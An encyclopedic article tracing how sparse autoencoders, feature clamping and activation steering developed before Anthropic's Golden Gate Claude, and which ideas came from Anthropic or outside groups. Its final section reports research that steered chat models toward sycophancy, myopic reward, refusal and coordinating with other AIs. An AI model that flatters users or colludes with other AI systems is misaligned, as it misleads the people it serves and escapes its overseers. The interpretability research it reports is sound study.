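# Golden Gate Claude and the origins of feature clamping at Anthropic

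## Features, sparse autoencoders and steering

Golden Gate Claude was an altered version of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet that was online for 24 hours in May 2024. Anthropic said that it would recommend spending ten dollars on driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll, and that it would probably say it looked like the bridge if asked about its appearance. In *Golden Gate Claude*, Willison reported that its first suggestion for a pet pelican's name was "Golden Gate".

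Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's internal state that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and they held the activity along that direction at a very high value while the model ran. They did not prompt the model to play a part or retrain it. By then, people outside Anthropic had trained the same kind of tool for finding such directions, and others had changed the output of language models by adding vectors to their internal state. How much of the demonstration grew out of Anthropic's own research, how much Anthropic took from elsewhere, and how much merely resembles other work depends on its exact components.

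### The residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a transformer, the usual design, the model first converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers) called its embedding. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Attention layers bring in information from other tokens, while MLP layers work on each token separately. Each layer adds its output to the vector, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each token's vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into probabilities for the next token.

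Layers only add to the stream, so whatever enters it stays there unless a later layer cancels it. A vector inserted at a middle layer can therefore affect all the layers after it. The stream also has no preferred axes. Rotating the whole space, and rotating the matrices that interact with it to match, would leave the model's behaviour exactly the same, so there is no particular reason to expect the 500th entry of the vector to stand for anything.

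### Features and superposition

A concept is more likely to correspond to a direction in a model's activation space than to a single entry in the activation vector. The classic evidence comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to the vector for "queen". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) describe the activation vector in such a representation as a sum of directions, one for each feature, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. A feature, in this sense, is a direction that stands for one concept.

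Superposition is the hypothesis that neural networks store more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles to one another. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions exactly at right angles, but the number that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. Because these directions overlap slightly, an active feature makes others appear slightly active too, which is called interference. Networks can tolerate interference if features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active, because few are then active on the same input and a nonlinear step can filter out the small false readings.

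Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a small network. They trained it to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and to recover them through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

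That demonstration used a toy model, and the researchers said it was very unclear what would generalise to real networks. Later theory shows why recovering features calls for methods that search for a sparse explanation. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews results on how wide a layer must be for its features to be readable. For a single linear map to recover every combination of active features, the layer's width must grow nearly with the square of the number active. Methods that search for a sparse explanation need a width only roughly proportional to that number, up to a logarithmic factor.

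### The sparse autoencoder

Searching for sparse explanations is an old problem called dictionary learning. Given many vectors, the goal is to find a large set of directions such that each vector is a sum of only a few of them. Solving this exactly is computationally intractable in general. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, an earlier Anthropic paper, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tried several classic algorithms and settled on a cruder approximation, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which scaled to billions of training examples. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might find features that the network itself could not use, whereas an SAE has about the same power as one of the network's own MLP layers.

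The version behind the bridge feature comes from Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Its encoder computes one number per feature:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{enc}}_{i}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i\right)$$

Here **x** is the residual stream vector for one token, with *D* entries, rescaled so that its squared length averages *D*. The row of weights $\mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{enc}}_{i}$ acts as a template for feature *i*, and the dot product measures how well **x** matches it. The bias $b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i$ shifts the result, so that a negative bias works as a threshold. The output $f_i$ is the feature's activation, which is zero for most features on most tokens. The decoder then rebuilds the vector:

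$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + f_1(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_F$$

*F* is the number of features, **c** is a constant vector, and $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the decoder direction of feature *i*, the vector that the feature contributes when it is active. Training adjusts the encoder's weights and biases, the constant and the decoder directions so that this loss is small on average over the training vectors:

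$$\mathrm{loss}(\mathbf{x}) = \lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2 + \lambda\left(f_1(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert\mathbf{d}_1\rVert + \dots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert\mathbf{d}_F\rVert\right)$$

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes each active feature in proportion to its activation multiplied by the length of its decoder direction, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the penalty left out the decoder length, the SAE could reduce it to almost nothing by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction to compensate, while keeping the same reconstruction.

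In a small example of how the parts work together, the stream has three dimensions, the dictionary has four features whose decoder directions all have length 1, and the decoder constant is zero.

| Feature | Encoder weights | Encoder bias | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −0.75, 0) | 0 | (1, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1.25, 0) | 0 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | −1.5 | (0, 0, 1) |
| 4 | (0, −0.6, 0.8) | 0 | (0, −0.6, 0.8) |

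Let **x** = (5, 4, 1). The encoder gives 5 − 3 = 2 for feature 1 and 5 for feature 2. Features 3 and 4 are −0.5 and −1.6, which the ReLU sets to zero. The decoder adds 2 × (1, 0, 0) and 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) to get (5, 4, 0). The remainder, or reconstruction error, is (0, 0, 1).

Interference is visible here as well. A naive reading of feature 1, the dot product of **x** with its decoder direction, would give 5 rather than 2, since feature 2 contributes 3 along the same line. The −0.75 in the encoder cancels that contribution. (The overlap is exaggerated. In a space with thousands of dimensions, directions can sit much closer to right angles.)

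With λ = 3, the loss for this vector is 1 + 3 × 7 = 22. Switching on feature 3 would remove the remaining error but raise the penalty from 21 to 24, so the loss is lower with feature 3 off. The loss would be lower still if the encoder returned 4 instead of 5 for feature 2, because the squared error would rise to 2 but the penalty would fall to 18, for a total of 20. This bias toward smaller activations is known as shrinkage. Templeton and colleagues list it among the limitations of their method and believed that it significantly harmed SAE performance.

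The bridge feature came from an SAE with about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. Templeton and colleagues report only that their reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the remainder, which the SAE failed to reconstruct, may have accounted for as much as 35%.

The loss also has no term for meaning. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) points out that it rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and that whether the SAE has recovered the intended structure is a separate question. The label "Golden Gate Bridge" came afterwards, from looking at the text on which the feature was active. Evaluations that rely on such labels and similar scores call for some caution. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs whose directions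 had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether networks are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

### Steering

Researchers can look beyond a feature's label by changing the feature and observing what happens. Activation steering means changing a model's activations during a forward pass (one run of the network from input to output) to change its output. In the example above, adding 8 × (1, 0, 0) to **x** gives (13, 4, 1), which is equivalent to raising feature 1 from 2 to 10 and leaving everything else, including the remainder, unchanged. Feature clamping sets a feature to a fixed value, here 10, regardless of its previous value.

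*Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, a public explainer from Google (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025), describes a simpler method that raises the feature, runs the decoder, and replaces the original vector with the result. On the same numbers, this gives (13, 4, 0), which leaves out the remainder. Any change in the output then mixes the effect of the edit with the damage from an imperfect reconstruction, so Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend keeping the remainder.

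Successful steering is good evidence of what an edit does, but weaker evidence of how the unedited model works. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case from Makelov and colleagues (2024) in which an edit along one direction changed a model's answer as intended. The direction combined a part that tracked the concept but had no connection to the output with a part that could affect the output but was normally dormant. The edit passed a signal from the first part to the second, through a route that the model had not been using.

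A steering direction can come from contrasting prompts. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted the second set of activations from the first, and added a multiple of the difference to the stream while the model processed some other prompt. With more data one can average over many pairs, as *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) sets out. The other main source is a learned dictionary, in which every decoder direction is a candidate. (These do not exhaust the options: Turner and colleagues note earlier work that found steering vectors by gradient descent, that is, by optimising a vector until it produced the desired sentence.)

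To make a contrastive steering vector, a researcher has to choose the target concept in advance and write prompts for it. Training an SAE produces directions without a preselected target, but it is much more expensive and leaves the researcher with millions of unlabelled candidates to search. Templeton and colleagues say their steering differs from earlier work mainly in not requiring the concept to be chosen in advance and in the size of the model.

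### What would show a debt

Golden Gate Claude combines several things that need not share an origin: the bridge vector, the method that found it, the practice of changing activations to change output, and the software that records activations, alters them and lets a person try out features. Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary, so it is hard to see how anyone outside Anthropic could have found that particular vector, but anyone can train an SAE on a model whose activations they can record. Changing activations to change output is older than both Anthropic and the use of SAEs on large language models. Turner and colleagues trace it to 2016 work on image generators, where adding a vector could put a smile on a face. A company could write the software in-house while taking the idea from someone else's paper, or the reverse.

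For each of these, several kinds of evidence are relevant to whether Anthropic drew on outside work, meaning work by people it did not employ when it appeared.

Citation is the most direct evidence of influence. Templeton and colleagues state that their steering "extends prior work on steering models using other methods", so they knew of such work by the time they published and saw their own as continuing it. The statement doesn't show that they learned to steer from it. An acknowledgement that a particular design or tool came from a particular source would be much stronger evidence.

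Monte MacDiarmid co-wrote both the steering paper by Turner and colleagues and *Scaling Monosemanticity*. This is some evidence of a link between the two, since people carry methods with them. The version of the steering paper that lists him at Anthropic includes experiments on LLaMA-3, a model from 2024, so it doesn't by itself show where he worked when the group developed the method in 2023.

Shared code would be nearly decisive evidence of where the software came from. Turner and colleagues published their code, so anyone can look for traces of it in other public projects. Outsiders can compare little of the code written to run a proprietary model, so they have to rely on statements about who built what.

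Dates are mostly useful for ruling out influence, since nobody can borrow from work that doesn't exist yet. Earlier work may still have had no influence on later work. The relevant date is the first public appearance, often a blog post or interim report released months before the paper.

Similarity alone is weak evidence of borrowing, because researchers in this field have developed closely matching methods independently. Turner and colleagues say that Li and colleagues independently developed a similar steering method, also in 2023. Two groups may also be drawing on the same earlier work. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), from outside Anthropic, equates the search for features with the same classic dictionary learning problem that Bricken and colleagues set out to solve. Bricken and colleagues describe that line of outside work as an independent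 response to *Toy Models of Superposition*. If they are right, the resemblance is partly due to the outside researchers having read Anthropic's work.

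## Sparse autoencoders at Anthropic and outside it, 2022 to October 2023

Anthropic and the outside groups drew on dictionary learning, a method much older than large language models. In the 1990s Bruno Olshausen and David Field asked whether the visual cortex represents an image as a sum of a few elements from an overcomplete set, one with more elements than the data have dimensions. Arora and colleagues later used sparse coding, a close relative of dictionary learning, to find linear structure in word embeddings, and Subramanian and colleagues found similar structure with a sparse autoencoder. In 2021 Zeyu Yun, Yubei Chen, Olshausen and Yann LeCun applied dictionary learning to the residual stream of a 12-layer transformer, treating all layers at once. According to Bricken and colleagues, the resulting set was undercomplete, with fewer directions than dimensions, whereas undoing superposition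 requires more directions than dimensions.

### Anthropic's proposal and Conjecture's test

*Toy Models of Superposition*, published by Anthropic researchers in September 2022, described three ways to deal with features in superposition. Developers could build models without superposition, perhaps by encouraging few neurons to be active at a time. Researchers could use dictionary learning to look for an overcomplete set of directions in the activations of an unmodified trained model. They could also combine the two approaches. Anthropic later tried all three.

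Bricken and colleagues use a single neuron to illustrate why the attempt to build models without superposition failed. Suppose the neuron can only be on or off, and the data contain four equally common inputs, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only on A, the network predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the network always has to guess between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even without superposition. When Anthropic's team trained models whose neurons typically fired alone, many neurons still responded to unrelated things. The problem with the standard dictionary learning algorithms was overfitting.

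Meanwhile, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the AI safety company Conjecture had tested the simplest version of dictionary learning. In *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, published in December 2022, they checked whether an SAE would find the right features when they already knew what those were. They drew random directions in a space to serve as the features, twice as many as the space had dimensions, and made each data point by adding up a few of them at random strengths. To make the data more realistic, they made some features more common than others and made some tend to occur together. Then they trained an SAE to reconstruct the data with a sparsity penalty, without showing it the true directions.

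They scored the result by matching each true direction to the learned direction with the highest cosine similarity, then averaging those similarities. A score of 1 would mean that the SAE had recovered every true direction exactly. The SAE recovered nearly all of them when the penalty was within a range spanning almost a factor of ten. This slightly surprised them, because they had thought it plausible that an SAE would learn directions that reconstructed the data well but had not generated it. That did happen when the penalty was too weak. They also didn't need to know the exact number of features, since dictionaries up to eight times the true size still worked, though larger ones needed a stronger penalty.

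The same method gave unclear results on a real model. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge trained a small six-layer transformer on Wikipedia text and then trained SAEs on its MLP activations. Since nobody knew the true features, they relied on three indirect signs that had worked on the toy data:

- features that never activated, which had appeared when the dictionary was too large or the penalty too strong
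- a flat region in the loss as the penalty increased
- agreement between dictionaries of different sizes, on the theory that there are many ways to be wrong but only one way to be right

None of these looked as it had on the toy data. In particular, dictionaries of different sizes often contained quite different features, so Conjecture could not say whether the SAEs had found anything real. The supervisor of the follow-up project (evidently Sharkey) later commented on the report that he strongly suspected the SAEs had been undertrained. *Minor sparse coding update*, by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, presented further work, mostly from January and February 2023, on a much smaller model whose residual stream had 16 entries. The plots for this model looked much more like those from the toy data.

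The December report also presented what Conjecture called very weak evidence that a model with a residual stream of 256 entries had more than 100,000 features. If this was right, extracting the features of the largest models might cost more than training those models, and the researchers wrote that building models without superposition, an approach Anthropic eventually abandoned, was looking increasingly attractive. Sharkey later regretted publishing the figure because he thought many readers had made too much of it despite the caveats.

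### Features in Pythia, September 2023

Conjecture's code was proprietary, so outside researchers first had to rebuild the experiment. *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, from June 2023, reproduced the toy result with public code. Logan Smith then trained SAEs on one MLP layer of a six-layer language model. He found features such as one for dollar signs in mathematical typesetting, and afterwards trained SAEs on the same model's residual stream. Hoagy Cunningham added automated scoring of the features.

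In September the two of them, with Aidan Ewart, Robert Huben and Sharkey, published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024. None of the five listed a frontier laboratory as an affiliation. They mainly studied the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, public language models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They used the same weights for each SAE's encoder and decoder because they thought the same direction should both detect and represent a feature. A typical training run used 5 million to 50 million activation vectors and finished in under an hour on a single GPU.

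To measure whether the features were interpretable, Cunningham and colleagues used a method developed at OpenAI. GPT-4 described a feature after reading text fragments that activated it. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the feature's activation on other fragments, and the feature's score was the correlation between predicted and actual values. The first five features in one dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57. On average, SAE features in the early layers scored far higher than random directions, the stream's own axes, and the directions found by principal component analysis and independent component analysis (ICA). The advantage shrank with depth. SAE features scored about the same as ICA directions by layer 4 of the smaller model, and only slightly higher than the alternatives in its last layer. Cunningham and colleagues thought this might reflect a weakness of SAEs in later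 layers, but also that features there are often best described by their effect on the output, which the scores did not measure.

The reconstructions also lost a lot of information. When the researchers replaced the layer 2 residual stream of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing among) rose from 25 to 40.

### Anthropic's one-layer transformer, October 2023

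A few weeks later, on 4 October 2023, Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*. Its researchers studied a much simpler model in far more detail. They trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons on 100 billion tokens of public text, then trained SAEs of different sizes on 8 billion MLP activation vectors. Most of the analysis concerns a dictionary of 4,096 features, eight times the number of neurons.

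| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M | One-layer transformer trained for the purpose |
| Activations | Mainly the residual stream, with 512 or 1,024 entries | MLP layer, with 512 neurons |
| Dictionary size | Half to eight times the number of entries | 512 to 131,072 features |
| Vectors used to train an SAE | 5 to 50 million | 8 billion |
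| Encoder and decoder weights | Shared | Separate |

One of the features responds to Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training tokens were in Arabic script, but they made up 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which its activation was above 5. Among tokens that barely activated it, only a quarter were Arabic. The neuron most correlated with the feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so someone examining the model one neuron at a time would probably have missed it. The team also trained a second transformer from a different random starting point, trained a dictionary on it, and found a matching feature whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with the original's.

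The researchers picked this example because it was easy to analyse, so they also checked a random sample. Adam Jermyn, a co-author, scored 162 features and neurons on a scale up to 14 without knowing which was which. He looked at several levels of activation for each, because a neuron can seem to have one meaning if you look only at the text that activates it most. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he could not form a hypothesis. Automated scoring with Claude also ranked features above neurons.

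The size of the dictionary also affected what counted as a feature. The dictionary with 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. The dictionary with 4,096 had three. One responded more to letters and another more to digits. The researchers could not explain the third at first, but then noticed that it responded to base64 strings that decode to ordinary text. They called this division of one feature into several "feature splitting". A label like "base64" therefore depends on the dictionary as well as the model, as does any later label.

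The share of the layer that the features accounted for is harder to determine. Replacing the MLP activations with the SAE's reconstruction raised prediction loss by 21% as much as deleting the layer's output did, so the features recovered 79% of what the layer contributed. The largest dictionary recovered 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues warned against reading too much into these percentages, since a long tail of rare features might account for the rest.

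They also considered whether the features described the model or only patterns in its training text. As a control, they shuffled the weights of their transformer and trained an SAE on the result. Many of its features responded to single tokens, and the researchers could make little sense of the others. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) later weakened this control by finding broadly similar scores on SAE quality metrics for random and trained transformers, across model sizes and layers. High interpretability scores are therefore weaker evidence about what a model has learned than they seemed in 2023. A feature's effect on the output is better evidence, because an SAE trained to reconstruct activations gets no information about how the rest of the model uses them.

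### What Anthropic took from the outside work

The two 2023 papers are similar enough to raise the question of whether one borrowed from the other, and both teams addressed it. Cunningham and colleagues wrote that the Conjecture report had motivated their project and that they were building on it, and they took the problem of superposition from *Toy Models*. Their paper came out too early to discuss *Towards Monosemanticity*, but they thanked Jermyn for feedback on earlier drafts, so at least one of Anthropic's core contributors had seen their work before publishing his own.

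Bricken and colleagues described the project that led to the Pythia paper as "a parallel investigation by our colleagues" and listed Cunningham, Smith, Huben and Ewart among those who had commented on Anthropic's draft. They also said that the project's findings on deeper models made them more confident that their own would generalise. They credited the Conjecture report more explicitly, writing that Sharkey and his co-authors "deserve credit for focusing on dictionary learning and especially the sparse autoencoder approach", whereas Anthropic had been exploring it as one of several parallel approaches.

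This is a generous acknowledgement, but it does not quite say that Anthropic got the idea from Conjecture. Three days after Anthropic's publication, a co-author of the Pythia paper wrote in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* that he thought both teams had followed Sharkey's lead, but added, "I don't know how directly Anthropic was inspired by that post."

Trenton Bricken's role is the best clue to whether Conjecture's work influenced Anthropic's. According to Anthropic's statement of contributions, he first implemented SAEs there and argued for using them. He is also the first person Conjecture thanked for comments on its December 2022 report, and by June 2023, according to the replication post, he had reproduced the toy experiment at Anthropic. He therefore knew Conjecture's result well, probably before it was public. I would not conclude more than that, if only because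 Conjecture also drew on ideas from Anthropic.

Conjecture's report starts from Anthropic's work on superposition. In the appendix, Conjecture tests an idea from a 2022 paper by Bricken and others, that autoencoders trained on noisy data learn sparse features.

In the later comment, Sharkey estimated that the report had probably saved "the Anthropic/superposition mechanistic interpretability agenda" between 0.1 and 4 months. That seems about right for a simple method that Anthropic was already considering and that someone else showed to work on toy data.

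Outside work also had a smaller but more definite influence on Anthropic's 2023 SAE, which subtracted a learned constant from each activation vector before encoding it. Bricken and colleagues said that observations by Hobbhahn, an outside researcher, had motivated the experiments that led them to add this step. The encoder that produced the bridge feature has no such step, though its bias can have the same effect. Other parts of the design came from within Anthropic. Bricken and Adly Templeton introduced a procedure for restarting features that had stopped activating, and Anthropic kept the encoder and decoder weights separate after finding that the encoder learned directions tilted away from similar features, which helped distinguish them. Neel Nanda, one of several outside researchers whom Anthropic invited to comment on the paper, had replicated its core results and also found that the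 two sets of directions differed in his own SAE, with a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a feature's encoder and decoder directions.

The SAE behind Golden Gate Claude reads the residual stream, like the SAEs in the outside work, rather than MLP activations, as in Anthropic's first paper. This does not show that Anthropic copied the choice from the Pythia paper, because Yun and colleagues had used the residual stream in 2021 and Bricken and colleagues mentioned it as an option. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, apparently by a member of the Pythia team, described the 2024 architecture as almost identical to what both teams had been using eight months earlier. The two groups had also become less separate by August 2024, when Cunningham was writing for Anthropic's interpretability team (*Circuits Updates*, 2024).

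### Removing, patching and pinning features

Both 2023 papers went beyond describing features and changed them while the model ran. The simplest change is ablation, which removes a feature's contribution. If feature *i* has activation $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ and decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, Anthropic replaced the activation vector **x** with

$$\mathbf{x} - f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

and let the model carry on. This leaves the reconstruction error in place. When the researchers ablated the Arabic feature on a short Arabic text, the model became worse at predicting every token in Arabic script and better at predicting a full stop.

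Cunningham and colleagues did much the same in Pythia, lowering the vector along a feature's direction only until the feature was no longer active. Removing a feature that responded to apostrophes most reduced the score of the token "s", which follows the apostrophe in words like "let's". They also used ablation to trace how features depend on one another. For a last-layer feature that predicts a closing parenthesis, they removed features from the previous layer one at a time and measured how much the target feature's activation fell. They then repeated this through earlier layers to build a tree of causes.

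Their patching experiment is closer to clamping. It used sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which the model should complete with "Bob". The researchers first ran the model on a target sentence with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob" and recorded the feature activations at each token. Then they ran it on the original sentence and gave a chosen set of features, *F*, the values recorded from the target:

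$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \sum_{j\in F}\left(\bar{f}_j - f_j(\mathbf{x})\right)\mathbf{d}_j$$

Here $\bar{f}_j$ is the value from the target sentence. If the patch worked, the model's predictions would move towards those it had made for "Vanessa". In layer 11 of Pythia-410M, the researchers needed to patch fewer SAE features than PCA directions to get equally close to the target predictions, and they changed the vector less. An SAE trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage. Sparser dictionaries reconstructed the activations less accurately, so they could not get as close to the target however many features the researchers patched.

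If a feature has the value 10 on the target sentence, patching it makes the same edit at that token as clamping it to 10. Patching takes its values from another sentence, and they change from token to token. It is used to find out which features matter for a particular answer. To clamp a feature, someone chooses one value and holds the feature there whatever the input. Cunningham and colleagues had the arithmetic for clamping in September 2023 and hoped their method would lead to greater "steerability", but they did not use it in their paper to steer open-ended text.

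In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic gave their one-layer model the numbers from 1 to 10, separated by commas, which it would normally continue with more numbers. They then set the Arabic feature to the highest value they had observed and sampled text from the model. They called this pinning the feature, and reported that text generated with pinned features matched the features' interpretations. More generally, they reported that removing a feature such as base64 lowered the probabilities one would expect it to lower, and that artificially activating it produced the corresponding behaviour.

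Anthropic had clamped features in *Towards Monosemanticity* about seven months before Golden Gate Claude. Its announcement of that paper, titled *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, already presented features as "a targeted way to steer models". Of the SAE studies discussed here, *Towards Monosemanticity* is the first to hold a single feature at a fixed high value during text generation, although the Pythia paper had edited feature values a few weeks earlier. Tom Henighan produced the pinned samples, and Templeton, later the first author of *Scaling Monosemanticity*, built the tools for large-scale ablation. This is good evidence that clamping SAE features had roots inside Anthropic, however much the SAE itself owed to work elsewhere.

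Much work remained before Anthropic could make a chatbot preoccupied with the Golden Gate Bridge. In a one-layer model, the MLP's output goes almost directly to the scores for the next token, so raising a feature adds a nearly fixed amount to each token's score. A feature that responds to base64 also makes base64 more likely, and each new piece of base64 activates the feature again. Raising such a feature can change which characters the model writes without any later layers having to process the change. In a deep model, a feature in a middle layer has to act through many later layers, and Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that they had no conclusive argument even for the assumption that larger activations have larger effects there. They thought scaling SAEs to such models had become mainly an engineering problem, and possibly a very expensive one. For a single MLP layer with 10,000 neurons,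 a dictionary 100 times as wide would need about 20 billion parameters.

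## Steering outside Anthropic, 2023 to April 2024

When Anthropic pinned features in its one-layer model in October 2023, other researchers were already steering a 48-layer model. They got their steering directions from pairs of prompts rather than from a dictionary of features. The clearest examples of steering with SAE features outside Anthropic came in March and April 2024.

Researchers first added vectors, such as the smile vectors of 2016, to activations in image generators. Early steering methods for language models needed some optimisation. In 2020 Dathathri and colleagues used a separate classifier for an attribute such as positive sentiment to adjust the model's activations as it generated text. In 2022 Subramani and colleagues ran gradient descent to find each new steering vector. In 2023 Turner and colleagues dropped the optimisation and computed their vectors by running the model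 on two short prompts.

### Activation addition on GPT-2 XL

Turner and colleagues called their method activation addition. They made the anger vector by subtracting the activations for "Calm" from those for "Anger", as they did with "Love" and "Hate". They subtracted token by token, just before a chosen layer, and added a multiple of the difference at the same layer while the model processed a new prompt.

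If $\mathbf{x}_t$ is the residual stream vector for token *t* of the new prompt, the edited vector is

$$\mathbf{x}'_t = \mathbf{x}_t + c\,(\mathbf{h}^{+}_t - \mathbf{h}^{-}_t)$$

where $\mathbf{h}^{+}_t$ and $\mathbf{h}^{-}_t$ are the recordings from the two steering prompts and *c* is the coefficient.

They mostly worked with GPT-2 XL, a public OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters and 1,600 entries in each residual stream vector. For the anger vector they used layer 20 and a coefficient of 10, and the new prompt was "I think you're". The model splits "Anger" into "An" and "ger", and "Calm" into "Ca" and "lm". The same start token comes before each pair, and its activations cancel in the subtraction, so the edit changes the stream at only two places, the tokens "I" and "think". It still affects everything the model writes next, because the attention layers above layer 20 carry information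 forward from those two tokens.

Without the vector, the model wrote one continuation about how much the average American spends on advertising, but with it, the model called the reader an obscene name and complained about being banned from Reddit.

The researchers tested whether adding the vector was just an indirect way of putting the word "Anger" into the prompt. They took the difference between the embeddings of the two steering prompts, before any layer had processed them, and added it at layer 20 in place of the ordinary vector. The completions became barely angrier, if at all. When they took the difference just before layer 2 and added it at layer 20, the completions became noticeably angrier, though some were friendly and the effect was weaker than with the ordinary vector. Most of the vector's effect must therefore have come from the model's processing of the word.

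This evidence comes from reading a few completions. The group tested a wedding vector more systematically. They made the vector by subtracting the activations for a blank prompt from those for "weddings", then generated 200 short continuations of "I went up to my friend and said" for each layer at which they could add it. About 2% of unsteered continuations contained a word related to weddings, compared with more than 90% when they added the vector at layer 6.

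They also measured how well the steered model predicted ordinary web text. Its perplexity fell to 0.875 of the normal value on text about weddings and barely changed on other text (0.994). Putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence helped almost as much on wedding text (0.890) but made predictions on other text worse (1.132). A steering vector can therefore make a topic more likely with less harm to other predictions than mentioning the topic in the prompt, at least at this modest strength.

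The group displayed 11 of the 12 vectors that they thought showed a distinct ability, choosing the most compelling of the first three pairs of completions for each. They also published failures. Adding "Love" without subtracting "Hate" did not make the model more loving, and a different wedding vector, made from two full sentences, produced garbled text at a coefficient of 100. In later tests on the larger model OPT, steering led the model to continue 43.2% of positive film reviews negatively, up from 17.5%, but a measure of disfluency rose from 8.95 to 24.2.

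In one successful example, the researchers subtracted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower is in France" from those for "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" and added the result before layer 24. The model then completed a sentence about where people flock to see the tower by naming the Vatican. The example resembles Golden Gate Claude mainly because both involve a landmark. The vector changed where the model placed the tower, whereas the bridge feature made a chatbot bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

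An earlier version of the activation addition paper, whose abstract mentions only GPT-2, lists Monte MacDiarmid as an independent scholar and nobody as an employee of a frontier laboratory. MacDiarmid wrote most of the main library code, so he did this work before he joined Anthropic. Chris Olah and Tristan Hume, who co-wrote *Toy Models of Superposition* at Anthropic, commented on an earlier draft. The acknowledgement of their comments is undated, but it is strong evidence that Anthropic's interpretability researchers knew of the method by the time they published their own steering results in 2024.

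### Averaging over many prompts

A vector made from one pair of prompts also reflects their other differences, including grammar and length. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), Nina Rimsky (who now publishes as Nina Panickssery), Gabrieli and colleagues reduced this noise by averaging the vectors from hundreds or thousands of pairs. They worked mainly with the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat, a public chatbot model from Meta.

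Each pair consisted of the same multiple-choice question with a different answer letter at the end. One letter stood for the behaviour they wanted, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and the other for its opposite. They recorded the residual stream at the answer letter and averaged the differences:

$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\mathbf{a}^{+}_i - \mathbf{a}^{-}_i\right)$$

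Here *N* is the number of questions, and $\mathbf{a}^{+}_i$ and $\mathbf{a}^{-}_i$ are the activations for the two answers to question *i*. Since the question is the same for both answers, the subtraction removes most of what is specific to that question. The answer letters still strongly affect the difference, because the activations always clustered by whether the answer was "A" or "B". This effect averages out if the wanted behaviour is "A" in some questions and "B" in others.

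Activation addition produces a different vector for each token of the steering prompts and adds these vectors at the start of the new prompt. Contrastive activation addition produces a single vector, which the researchers added at every token after the user's prompt. The model was therefore steered the same way throughout its reply, as Golden Gate Claude later was.

In a later version of the paper, the group had GPT-4 score the 7B model's answers to 50 open-ended questions per behaviour. Adding the vector for "myopic reward", a preference for smaller, sooner rewards, raised the average score from 1.65 to 4.38, and subtracting it lowered the score to 0.20. Other vectors had less effect. The refusal vector left the score at 4.62, and the vector for coordinating with other AIs raised the score whether the researchers added or subtracted it.

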